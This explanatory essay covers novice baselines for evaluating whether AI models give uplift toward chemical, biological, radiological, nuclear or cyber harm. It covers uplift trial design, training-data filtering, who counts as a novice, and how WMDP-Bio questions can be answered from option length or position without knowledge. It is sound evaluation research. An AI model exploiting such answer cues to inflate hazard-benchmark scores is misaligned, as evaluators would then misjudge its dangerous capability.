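# Novice baselines for judging whether an AI model's hazardous performance reflects knowledge or capability

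## What a novice baseline can and cannot settle

A novice baseline is the score that people without training in a hazardous field reach on a set of tasks. Evaluators use it to interpret the score of an AI model, mostly a large language model, on the same tasks, which come from biology, chemistry, nuclear science and computer security. Several developers have tied stronger safeguards to whether a model could give real help to a person with little training who wants to cause serious harm, so somebody has to judge whether a given model could. A baseline can also be the performance of specialists, people restricted to web search, random guessing or another model, provided the evaluator states which.

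OpenAI's release of the model o1-preview in September 2024 illustrates the difficulty. In the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, OpenAI argued that o1-preview could not meaningfully help a novice to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, because such work takes laboratory skills that the model could not replace. Its evidence was three multiple-choice tests. One of them, ProtocolQA, tests the ability to find errors or gaps in written molecular biology procedures, and the final model answered 81% of it correctly. OpenAI printed no human score next to that figure. A month later, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, reported that random guessing gives 20% and that experts with access to Google had scored about 79% when the benchmark's creators tested them.

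The model had therefore matched specialists on a test that OpenAI offered as evidence that it could not help a beginner, but this does not prove that it could. According to the analysis, a test supports a claim of inability only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. o1-preview did not clearly fail ProtocolQA, so the test did not support the claim of inability, but nobody had shown what a beginner could do with the model at a laboratory bench. There is a similar gap in the evidence on later, stronger models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported a score of 52.0% on its Virology Capabilities Test, higher than that of any human expert who had taken it. The report includes an expert reference (the score of trained specialists on the same tasks under stated conditions) but no group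 of novices.

### Two meanings of "capability"

Part of the problem is that evaluators use the word "capability" in two senses. Sometimes it means general reasoning, as opposed to stored knowledge. General reasoning is the ability to work out an answer in any field from information that is widely known or provided. Stored knowledge is the domain facts that a model learned in training and can produce without consulting a source. At other times, capability means completing a task correctly, as opposed to talking about it well.

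A model may have some of the abilities a task requires and lack others. It could recall every published fact about a technique and still give useless advice when an experiment goes wrong, or reason well about an unfamiliar procedure but be unable to do the physical work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had removed text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. They measured the effect mainly with a four-option multiple-choice test, and they describe what it measures as "proxy knowledge" in some places and "proxy capabilities" in others. "Knowledge" is the safer word for a test of that kind. Capability in the demanding sense of completing a task may require stored knowledge, general reasoning, hands-on skill or all three. Hands-on skill here means the practised ability to do physical laboratory work,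 which is part of what biologists call tacit knowledge.

### Three questions behind one score

When a model scores 80% on hazard-related questions, people tend to run three questions together.

Human scores do little to show whether a model's score comes from stored knowledge or general reasoning. If novices miss a question, they probably lack a fact, but their failure is compatible with the model either recalling that fact or inferring the answer from school biology. Distinguishing the two requires changing what the model knows, or the information it is given, and measuring how its score changes.

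Success on test questions needs separate evidence to show that it carries over to doing the task. Evaluators cannot ask a model or a volunteer to build a weapon, so they choose a proxy task, a harmless task on which success should indicate ability on the hazardous one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how this reasoning works in a safety case for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. One step in the template, called substitution, replaces the claim that the model is poor at discovering software vulnerabilities with the claim that it fails a set of vulnerability-discovery exercises. Substitution holds only if the exercises and test conditions represent real vulnerability discovery, which must be supported by expert judgement or experiments with baselines. The sample claim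 at the bottom of the argument is that the system did not score higher than a baseline called a "Cybersecurity Apprentice".

The substitution can fail even between two tests that look alike. In the discussion under the o1-preview analysis, a commenter suggested that BioLP-bench, another test of errors in laboratory procedures, might simply be harder than ProtocolQA, since experts also scored about half as much on it. BioLP-bench's developer pointed out that GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA, 53% and 48%, but scored 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-bench. Greater difficulty explains why both models scored lower on BioLP-bench, but does not readily explain why Claude's score dropped so much further.

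Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe limits that apply to every model score. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set. A score also sets only a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one class in a benchmark. When another team put different supporting software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

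Uplift is how much access to a model improves people's performance over what they achieve with public tools alone. To measure it for novices, an evaluator needs an internet-only control, a group of novices who do the task with web search and other public sources but no language model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several rival definitions of uplift. A RAND paper counts any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI safety institute ties the term to harmful tasks and malicious users. OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's own score from one version to the next, which involves no people.

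The same paper gives reviewers a template sentence to fill in with the population and task, the kind of AI access the study assigned people, the estimated change in what they achieved, the alternative against which that change was measured, and the period. An uplift claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes further than its evidence. o1-preview's 81% doesn't fit, because OpenAI didn't assign anyone a kind of AI access when it produced the number.

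A novice baseline bears directly on uplift and only indirectly on a model's knowledge or on practical capability. If a model recites a procedure that is also the first search result, it has real stored knowledge but provides almost no uplift. If novices with a model answer written questions far better than novices with a search engine, the uplift is real, but it may disappear in laboratory work.

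### What each comparison identifies

A full set of comparisons has eight rows. The guessing floor is the score reachable without domain knowledge, by chance or by using clues in the answer options. A novice is a person with no training in the hazardous domain whose qualifications fall between a stated minimum and maximum. A filtered model is one that developers trained from scratch after removing text on the hazardous domain from its training data. A closed-book test gives the model only the questions, while an open-book test adds a passage that contains the answer.

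| Who answers | Conditions | Score to compare with | What the difference identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing strategy | Random choice, or clues in the options | None | The floor itself |
| Novice, unaided | No search, no model | Guessing strategy | General education and common sense |
| Novice with internet | Public sources, no language model | Novice, unaided | What public information adds |
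| Novice with model | Public sources and a language model | Novice with internet | Uplift |
| Expert | Specialists, with stated time and tools | Novice with internet | What training adds to searching |
| Model alone | Closed-book, nobody assisting | Novice with model | What novices lose or add when they use the model |
| Filtered model, closed-book | Questions only | Model alone | Stored knowledge that came from the removed text |
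| Filtered model, open-book | Questions and a passage with the answer | Filtered model, closed-book | Ability to use the facts once somebody supplies them |

Each reading holds only if the two rows differ in one respect. The questions and scoring must be the same, people need comparable time and motivation, and a filtered model must be compared with an unfiltered model of the same size and design. Few studies fill more than half the table. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) filled four rows in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. Models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

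### An example with invented numbers

The scores in this example are invented. On a test with four options per question, guessing yields 25%, novices with internet access score 45%, experts score 60%, and the model alone scores 80%. A filtered twin of the model scores 50% closed-book and 78% open-book.

Novices scored 20 points above the floor (45 − 25), so a person with a search engine can find or work out some of the answers. Nobody tested novices without search, so we don't know how much it helped. Experts scored another 15 points higher (60 − 45), which reflects the benefit of their training on these questions in the time allowed. With twice the time, they might have reached 70. The model scored 20 points above the experts (80 − 60), which supports the claim that it answers these questions better than the specialists who sat the test, but doesn't show who would do better in a laboratory.

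The 35-point gap between the model and the novices with internet (80 − 45) is the figure most open to misuse. It does not measure uplift, because no novice in the example has used the model. If novices accepted every answer the model gave, they would score 80, an uplift of 35 points. If they distrusted it or asked poor questions, they might score 55, an uplift of 10. They could also do better than the model by catching its mistakes with a search. The gap is a reason to run the human study but cannot replace it.

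Removing the hazardous text lowered the model's score by 30 points (80 − 50). If the two models match in every other way, those points depended on what the model had learned from that text. The filtered model still scores 25 points above the floor (50 − 25). Those points could come from general reasoning, ordinary biology that the filter rightly left in, hazardous passages that it missed, or clues in the options that the floor did not capture.

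The 30 points measure how much the score depended on the removed text, and reasoning may have contributed to all of them. A question may require both a specialist fact and an inference from it. The filtered model misses that question because it lacks the fact, so the question counts toward the 30, but a model that had the fact and couldn't make the inference would have missed it too. The model's 55-point lead over guessing therefore can't be divided into 30 points of knowledge and 25 points of reasoning.

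With the passage, the filtered model regains 28 points (78 − 50), so it evidently can use the missing facts when it has them. It is less clear how much reasoning this took, because a passage that contains the answer may turn the question into a reading task. A fair test of whether filtering did lasting harm to the model's abilities would give the unfiltered model the same passage. The remaining 2-point gap (80 − 78) does not show that there was almost no such harm, because only the filtered model had the passage. If the unfiltered model scored 95 with it, the filtered model would be 17 points behind under equal conditions, and that gap would need an explanation.

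### Why the remedy depends on the answer

Filtering hazardous material out of training data can remove stored knowledge, but it is meant to leave general reasoning intact so that the model stays good at everything else. When users supply no material of their own, filtering removes more than half of the invented model's lead over guessing. The model recovers nearly all of that loss once a user pastes in the right passage. O'Brien and colleagues report the same pattern in real models, which lacked the hazardous knowledge but could use it when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. They therefore treat filtering as one layer of defence among several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, likewise counts online retrieval among the limits on what any training-time measure can guarantee.

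The internet-only control also helps show how much protection filtering provides. If novices with a search engine already find most of the facts that a filter removed, a filtered model connected to the web will presumably find them too, and filtering provides little protection. Filtering is more useful if the facts are so obscure that novices fail to find them in hours of searching, though a model may search better than a novice does.

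Filtering may also remove less than it appears to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that it seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A harder problem is whether a model can rebuild a dangerous fact from harmless pieces that passed the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as unresolved in practical settings, and cites experiments in which models inferred general knowledge from pieces scattered through their training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) recalls that early language models sometimes had knowledge that was seemingly absent from their training data, and that researchers could prompt one to produce basic French. Such knowledge may simply have come from fragments left in the data. The paper notes that unwanted fragments often sit inside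 otherwise innocent documents, so a filter that accepts or rejects whole documents will either let them through or discard good text with them. An evaluator who sees a filtered model score above the guessing floor therefore has to consider leakage before crediting the model with reasoning.

If most of the score turns out to come from reasoning, deleting more text from the training data will not help much. A developer would have to rely on controlling who can use the model, what it can retrieve and which answers it gives.

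### The harmful capability uplift framework

The uplift question has the most developed proposal. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), defines harmful capability uplift as how much an advanced model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They reviewed nine public evaluations of people using models on harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and only one had released its data.

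Their minimum design has three conditions. People work alone, with web search and the other resources they would normally have; the model works alone; and people work with the model. The model-alone condition is there to detect cases in which the person merely passes on the model's output. The main measure is a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H that of people without it. A value of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means that people did five times as well. A related ratio divides HAI by whichever is larger, H or the model's own score, and exceeds 1 only when person and model together beat both of them separately. If the invented novices scored 70 with the model, U would be 70/45, or about 1.6, and the related ratio 70/80, or about 0.9: clear uplift, from people who would have done better to copy the model's answers.

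When H is zero, the ratio U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", which calls for the closest scrutiny because it indicates that the model has made possible something that was impossible before. In a small study, one person's success can be enough to raise the flag. If none of ten people succeed without the model and one of ten succeeds with it, U is infinite.

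Multiple-choice tests cause the opposite problem. The paper recommends the ratio partly because it has no units, which allows comparison between studies, but a ratio of raw scores depends on how well people can score by guessing. With four options, people who know nothing score about 25%, so even a perfect score with the model gives a U of only 4. The paper's example of the smallest effect a study should be able to detect is a U of 5, which such a test could hardly ever show. The ratio suits tasks on which people who know nothing score near zero. For other tasks, evaluators would have to subtract the guessing score first, or report the difference in points beside the ratio.

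The fivefold threshold is also odd because Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety work a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. Before anyone claims that a model adds nothing, they therefore want at least 95% power (a 95% chance of detecting the effect if it exists) at the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, as well as equivalence tests, which check whether an effect lies within bounds fixed in advance. Yet the largest ratio in their own review is 2.5, and a study just large enough to detect a fivefold gain could easily miss a doubling.

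Other researchers weigh the two errors differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the false-alarm rate for new causal claims at 0.5%, a tenth of the conventional 5%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for such studies and favours close description of how novices work and go wrong. It argues that regulators do not currently face a single yes-or-no decision. A developer deciding on a release often does, and in that case the stronger argument is for guarding against misses.

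Human studies take months and new models appear faster than that, so the framework also includes a forecast. Vaccaro and colleagues would fit a regression that predicts U from a model's scores on public benchmarks. They would use different benchmarks for different hazards, because their term "AI capability" covers both general reasoning and domain-specific skills. New human trials would follow when the forecast crosses a threshold, or as spot checks.

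The proposal's most ambitious part concerns carry-over from proxy tasks. Experts would rate each task on 18 dimensions: four cognitive ones such as complexity and time horizon, six fields of knowledge, four kinds of resource, and four aspects of risk such as detectability and scale. A formula then turns the ratings of a proxy *p* and a target *t* into a similarity score, with weights *w* for the dimensions that matter most in the field:

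$$S(p,t) = \frac{w^T(v_p \odot v_t)}{\|w^T v_p\|\,\|w^T v_t\|}$$

The vectors *v* hold the ratings, and the symbol between them multiplies them dimension by dimension. A logistic curve converts S into the probability that the proxy is valid, meaning that uplift on the proxy correlates at 0.25 or more with uplift on the target. In the worked example, the proxy is a plan for making a harmless protein and the target is a plan for acquiring dual-use biological materials. The similarity is 0.78, and the probability of validity is 0.88.

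Vaccaro and colleagues present this as an illustration to refine by experiment. As printed, the similarity formula includes the weights once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so doubling every weight halves the similarity. The figure of 0.78 therefore can't be interpreted without the weights, which the paper does not list. The parameters of the logistic curve are also assumed. With them, a proxy with zero similarity to its target would still have a 68% chance of counting as valid, and one with a similarity of 1 would have a 91% chance, so the curve barely separates good proxies from bad. The standard for validity also differs between the main text and the appendix. The main text requires a proxy to explain more than 25% of the variance in results on new tasks (a correlation of at least 0.5), while the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6% of the variance.

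Even with better numbers, fitting the curve would require measuring uplift on the target tasks. Researchers cannot ethically do that, which is why they wanted proxies. The main text suggests showing that a proxy predicts results on similar harmless tasks, then extending the finding to the dangerous one. That last step is a large extrapolation in the worked example, because the harmless and dangerous tasks have nearly the same ratings for the knowledge they require but differ most on the four aspects of risk.

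## Deciding who counts as a novice

An evaluator recruiting people for a novice baseline needs a rule for whom to accept. The obvious source is AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out what a model would have to be able to do before the developer applies stronger safeguards. Most of these frameworks describe the person the developer is worried about, but the descriptions differ.

### The people in the frameworks

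Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026) sets one threshold at models that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to produce and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. This example covers both civil engineers and microbiologists, who would score very differently on a virology test.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is narrower about the field of study. Its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, reproduced in the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concerns help to novices, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The word "relevant" seems to exclude the civil engineer, but the definition leaves open how much biology or chemistry counts as basic. Fortune (2025), reporting on OpenAI's worry about "novice uplift", described a novice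 as somebody with limited scientific knowledge, which would include almost anyone. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, so the definition may not last.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold at uplift to "low to medium resourced actors", with no mention of their education. Its glossary doesn't define the term, but resources presumably mean money, equipment and helpers. An unemployed virologist with a few thousand dollars is a low-resourced actor in that sense, but she couldn't serve as a novice in a study of OpenAI's threshold. To test Google's threshold, an evaluator could recruit people with any amount of training and limit the cost of their plans.

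The frameworks also differ on what the person would have without the model. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. Both imply an internet-only control group, but today's volunteers may not match either baseline, because many have used language models for years and may have learned some science from them.

### A floor and a ceiling for each hazard

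Two recruiters working from any of these descriptions could easily disagree about the same applicant. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) has more usable criteria. It sets a floor (the least training a volunteer may have) and a ceiling (the most) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had volunteers write attack plans with and without a model, and specialists graded the plans.

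| Hazard | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, such as toxicology | An unfinished undergraduate major or minor in chemistry or a related field, or equivalent experience from work or a hobby |
| Biological | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science, such as genetics; anatomy, nutrition and ecology do not count | An unfinished major or minor in biology or a related life science, or equivalent experience from work or a hobby |
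| Radiological | One completed college-level course on topics related to radiation, such as health physics | An unfinished major or minor in physics or a related field that included courses such as nuclear physics or radiology |
| Nuclear | None | No more than two courses in nuclear science |

The range between floor and ceiling is wide. Advanced Placement classes, which American pupils take at secondary school, count toward the floor, so one volunteer in the chemical group might have taken a single school course and another might be a term away from a chemistry degree. The ceilings restrict only training in the hazard's own field. As written, they would let a physicist with a doctorate and one genetics course count as a novice in biology but exclude a biology graduate, who fits Anthropic's example of a basic technical background exactly. A finding of no uplift in this population therefore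 does not show whether a model would help some of the people Anthropic has in mind.

Gupta and colleagues set no minimum level of training for the nuclear group. They reason that introductory nuclear physics teaches little about weapon design, and that the main danger is somebody acquiring and smuggling fissile material, which no university course covers. People with a little training are then in practically the same position as people with none. But the different requirements make it hard to compare hazards. The study found confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons, where every volunteer had taken a course on radiation, while a volunteer in the nuclear group might have had no science at all. Some of the difference in uplift could therefore come from the volunteers' backgrounds.

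For the other three hazards, the paper gives two reasons to exclude people with no training. They could not turn a model's guidance into action, and they would face so many obstacles, from reading chemical names to working at a bench, that success would be implausible even with a very capable model. These reasons make sense for laboratory work, but the volunteers only had to produce a written plan. Language models are good at explaining chemical names to beginners, so untrained people might be able to write good plans with a model's help. An evaluator would want to know whether they can, but a study that excludes them assumes they cannot and would miss it if they could.

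Gupta and colleagues also give two reasons for the ceiling. The first is that safety frameworks are mostly about whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, which excludes experts. This seems a sound reason, if a limited one. The second is that experts are already capable, so including them would inflate the measured effect. This is doubtful in a randomised study, because experts would raise the scores of the groups with and without the model alike. The difference between the groups would shrink if experts had little left to gain. It would grow only if experts gained more from the model than novices did, which would be a reason to test experts too.

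### Students, humanities graduates and outside specialists

A novice criterion that sets a minimum level of training but no effective maximum can admit people with too much experience. For an early human study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 "student-level" participants who had taken at least one university biology course. This requirement did not exclude people who had taken many courses, and the second group turned out more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25. OpenAI blamed its method of finding participants and declined to draw strong conclusions about students from the results.

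Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI, worked with SecureBio and university researchers on the novice study by Zhang and colleagues. They recruited two groups of non-experts, one with backgrounds in science and technology and experience with the programming language Python, and the other from the humanities. If both groups do the same tasks under the same conditions, an evaluator can see how much a general technical education helps non-experts. The Python experience makes the comparison harder to interpret, because some tasks were computational and programming experience alone could explain a gap between the groups. The headline result, a fourfold gain in accuracy with a model, covers all the novices together.

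In GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the non-experts were specialists in other fields. A physicist might get a question on organic chemistry, for example. Rein and colleagues (2023) had people with doctorates, or studying for one, write the questions, and then gave each question to both non-experts and specialists in its field. The non-experts could use the whole web except language models, and spent over half an hour per question on average. They scored 34%, compared with 65% for specialists in the field and 25% for guessing.

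The GPQA design isolates domain knowledge better than the others do because it holds general ability high on both sides. An ordinary novice differs from an expert in many ways. The expert has studied the field, but has probably also had more years of education, reads technical papers faster and has more practice at searching the literature. With *E* for the experts' score, *S* for that of outside specialists and *L* for that of laypeople, all using the web, the usual gap splits into two parts:

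$$E - L = (E - S) + (S - L)$$

The gap between experts and outside specialists mainly reflects training in the field, while the gap between outside specialists and novices mainly reflects general education and research skill. In the invented example from the previous section, experts scored 60 and novices with internet access scored 45. If outside specialists had scored 55, only 5 of those 15 points would come from training in the field, and attributing the whole gap to "domain knowledge" would overstate its contribution by a factor of three. Even those 5 points would reflect more than facts, because a chemist also learns ways of reasoning about chemistry that a physicist lacks.

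The strongest system that Rein and colleagues tested on GPQA, based on GPT-4, answered 39% of the questions correctly, only slightly more than the outsiders. In November 2025, Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that most developers quote. A score that high leaves little room to distinguish leading models, but GPQA's approach to recruiting outsiders works as well as it did.

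The human scores on the Diamond subset should be reused with care, because Rein and colleagues built the subset from questions that both specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. The outsiders scored about 22% on it, below the guessing rate, largely because this selection removed the questions they had answered correctly. Their score therefore doesn't estimate what a clever outsider would score on fresh questions of the same kind.

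But outside specialists are a poor stand-in for the person with little training described in the frameworks. They search better than most people and are used to working through unfamiliar papers, so they would score too high as the internet-only control group and probably make uplift look too small. They suit tests of whether a model has information that an able person can't find in half an hour. A study that makes claims about uplift to people with little training should recruit volunteers from that group.

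### Choices that move the baseline

#### Self-report or a screening test

Most studies rely on applicants' own accounts of what they have studied. Gupta and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people about their degrees, coursework and experience with language models, vetted each person by hand, and ended up with 527 usable participants. Vetting catches inconsistent answers, but it probably misses people who taught themselves. People who hide expertise to stay below a study's maximum level raise the baseline, and people who exaggerate to meet a minimum lower it.

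A short test of the field, taken without search, would show whether a group of novices includes people with training. The group does if some participants score far above chance, or if scores on the short test strongly predict scores on the main tasks.

A multiple-choice test used to screen for novices needs to be fairly long, because lucky and unlucky guesses distort the results of a short one. Suppose the test has ten questions with four options each, and the evaluator rejects anyone who gets five or more right. About 8% of people who know nothing will be rejected because they guessed well. A person who knows three of the answers and guesses the other seven will pass as a novice 44% of the time. No test can detect someone who gets answers wrong on purpose, which is a real possibility when people are paid only if they qualify as novices.

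#### General education

More education raises the internet-only score, but its effect on uplift is less predictable because educated people may also use a model better. If a study reports uplift as a ratio, graduates can show a smaller ratio than school leavers even when both groups gain the same number of points. An evaluator could detect this by recording each participant's highest qualification and field, and reporting scores separately by education. Separate cohorts, like those of Scale AI and SecureBio, make this comparison more reliable, since a single pool may contain too few of the least or most educated people.

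#### Experience with language models

A novice in biology can be very good at getting answers out of a model. Some participants in both of Scale AI's cohorts had worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. Such experience should have little effect on an internet-only control group, but it raises the scores of novices who have a model, and so raises uplift. The comparison is also biased if most of the skilled users are in one group. Gupta and colleagues tried to prevent that by spreading each level of experience evenly across their groups. OpenAI gave its participants training and practice time with the model, which reduces the differences between them but also makes them better users than many beginners would be.

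When a model does much better alone than novices do with it, the novices may be using it poorly. Zhang and colleagues inferred from such a gap that their participants were not getting the models' best contributions. Researchers could check logs of what participants typed to see whether the less experienced users asked worse questions. For a safety decision, I expect the more serious error to be relying on a sample of unskilled users, because it makes a model look safer than it will be once everybody has had more practice.

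#### Motivation

Volunteers get tired and bored, unlike the determined person the frameworks describe. Low motivation lowers the baseline, and probably lowers the internet-only score most, because searching takes more effort than copying a model's answer. Uplift then looks larger than it would be among people who cared about the result.

Gupta and colleagues gave each volunteer a page describing the attacker's life history and motives, to help them take his point of view, and had facilitators check on them during a six-hour session. They also told the graders not to mark down plans written as brief notes, since a real attacker might have weeks or months to fill in the details. None of these measures shows whether the volunteers were trying hard.

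Time on task is a better clue to effort. In OpenAI's study, sessions could last up to five hours, but half of the student group finished within 3.16 hours and only two of the 100 participants ran out of time, so the limit held few people back. It is hard to tell from the times whether those who finished early had done all they could or stopped because the answer seemed good enough. An evaluator could find out by offering a randomly chosen part of each group a bonus for correct answers. If the bonus raises scores, the participants who weren't offered it had been holding back.

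### Whether novices are the wrong people to test

Some critics think novice baselines measure the wrong group. The people behind the best-known attacks had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior researcher in the army's biodefence laboratory. These critics worry most about someone who already knows a good deal but is stuck on one or two specific problems, such as a technique they have never used.

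Experts will probably also benefit from a new model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can spot errors in answers that sound confident. By the time a novice can complete a difficult procedure with a model's help, people with partial training may have been using similar models to get past obstacles for a year or more. A developer who waits for novices to succeed would therefore recognize the risk late.

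OpenAI's 2024 study fits this argument only loosely. Access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts had a research version of the model that answered dangerous questions directly, so their larger gain may be due to that version.

The main reply is about numbers. The extra successful attacks that a model makes possible in a group are roughly

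$$\text{extra attacks} = N \times p \times \Delta s$$

where *N* is the size of the group, *p* the share of its members who would try, and Δ*s* the rise in their chance of success. Take some round figures for the United States: 300 million people without specialist training, 200,000 with a doctorate in biology, and one person in a million who would try. That makes 300 would-be attackers among the novices and 0.2 among the experts. If a model raises the novices' chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, the result is 0.3 extra attacks. If it raises the experts' chance by ten percentage points, the result is 0.02.

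The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that *p* is the same in both groups, and nobody knows whether it is. It also counts every attack equally, although an expert's would probably do more damage. But the historical cases are weaker evidence against it than they seem. If success used to require training, all the successful attackers would have been trained, no matter how many untrained people wanted to attack. The worry about language models is that they might remove that requirement, and cases from before the models existed can't show whether this will happen.

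Both sides have a point, and the frameworks already partly reflect this. Anthropic has one threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds and another for novel weapons. The second concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. It depends on whether a model could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to track the threat more closely. A study of novices cannot test the novel-weapons threshold, however well the evaluator chooses them.

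It is worth testing several levels of skill in the same study, such as people with no training, people who have taken one course, graduates in the field and working specialists. The pattern across levels would help a developer choose a remedy. If only specialists gain, it might be enough to check who gets access to the most detailed help in that field. If people who have taken one course also gain, the safeguards have to work for every user. Testing several levels also makes the exact definition of a novice less important, because readers who define it differently can look at the level that fits their definition.

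Finding enough people is difficult. OpenAI's 100 participants were too few to detect anything but very large effects, and splitting them over four levels, with and without a model, would leave 12 or 13 in each group. Specialists are the hardest to find and differ most from one another, since a new postdoctoral researcher and a professor with 20 years in virology both qualify. One way around this is a crossover design, in which each specialist does two tasks of similar difficulty, one with the model and one without, and half of them start with the model. Each specialist's performance with the model is then compared with their own performance without it. However, what people learn from the model in the first task may help them in the second, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

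An evaluator who can afford to test only two skill levels would do best to test the group named in the framework and the group one level above it. If new models start to help the more skilled group but not the novices, the developer has some time to prepare before a model might reach the threshold.

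## Setting the guessing floor

Any novices an evaluator recruits will get some questions right without knowing the answers, and so will a model. For many tests with four options per question, the guessing floor should be higher than the 25% expected from random choice, because nobody has to choose at random. A question writer who wants the correct option to be strictly true often makes it longer and more carefully qualified than the others. A person who notices this can beat chance while knowing nothing about the subject.

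### A test that rewards long answers

WMDP-Bio is a public test of biology knowledge related to misuse, with 1,273 four-option questions. It is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing dangerous material, the specialists asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. *The WMDP Benchmark* treats low scores as more informative than high ones, because a model without the knowledge probably can't help with misuse, but knowledge alone is not enough. Developers still use the test, and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78% and 86% for four openly available models.

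O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. This rule requires no knowledge of biology and can be followed without reading the question, so 46% is a better floor for this test than the 25% expected from random guessing.

Other multiple-choice tests have similar weaknesses. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the answer options from three tests without the questions. In 11 of the 12 model-test pairs, the model beat a majority baseline, by up to 33 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that memorised answers alone explained this, and the models could sometimes infer the question from the options.

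Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen in training.

| Format | Chance | Score without the question |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 83% on TruthfulQA v2, a test of common misconceptions |
| Four options | 25% | 39% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions |
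| Ten options | 10% | 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU |

Adding options lowers the chance score but can make the right answer easier to pick out from clues in the options. A language model wrote the extra wrong answers in MMLU-Pro, and the trained model evidently learned to recognise them. Before training, that model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options, so many of these clues are too subtle for a casual guesser. A novice who takes a test once, without feedback, is more like the untrained model. An AI model that has practised on thousands of similar questions may be closer to the trained one.

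The position of the correct answer can also be a clue. *RippleBench* (2025) reports that in a large test that a language model generated from the topics of WMDP-Bio, the correct answer is C 44.1% of the time and D only 8.1%. Always picking C on that test would score almost as well as always picking the longest option on WMDP-Bio itself. Shuffling the options removes the position clue but not the length clue.

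### Two cleaner versions of WMDP-Bio

To make a cleaner test, O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models only the four answer options for each question. The models picked the correct option 55%, 51% and 50% of the time. The researchers then dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly and kept the other 868, which they call "robust". One of the models, Llama 3.3, has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

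Luck cannot explain so much overlap. Three models guessing at random would have about 20 correct answers in common across the 1,273 questions. With the scores above, they would have about 180 in common if their successes were unrelated.

But some of the 405 questions probably reward knowledge of biology as well as test-taking tricks. One published example asks what a certain viral enzyme does. The correct option is the longest, but the other three also contradict textbook virology, so a model that knows some biology could pick the true statement without seeing the question.

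The other cleaner test never shows the options side by side. The researchers first used OpenAI's model o3 to find 197 questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. That left 1,076. For each of these, they took the question *q* and measured how probable the model found each candidate answer *a* as its continuation. Long answers are less probable simply because they contain more words, so the researchers corrected for length:

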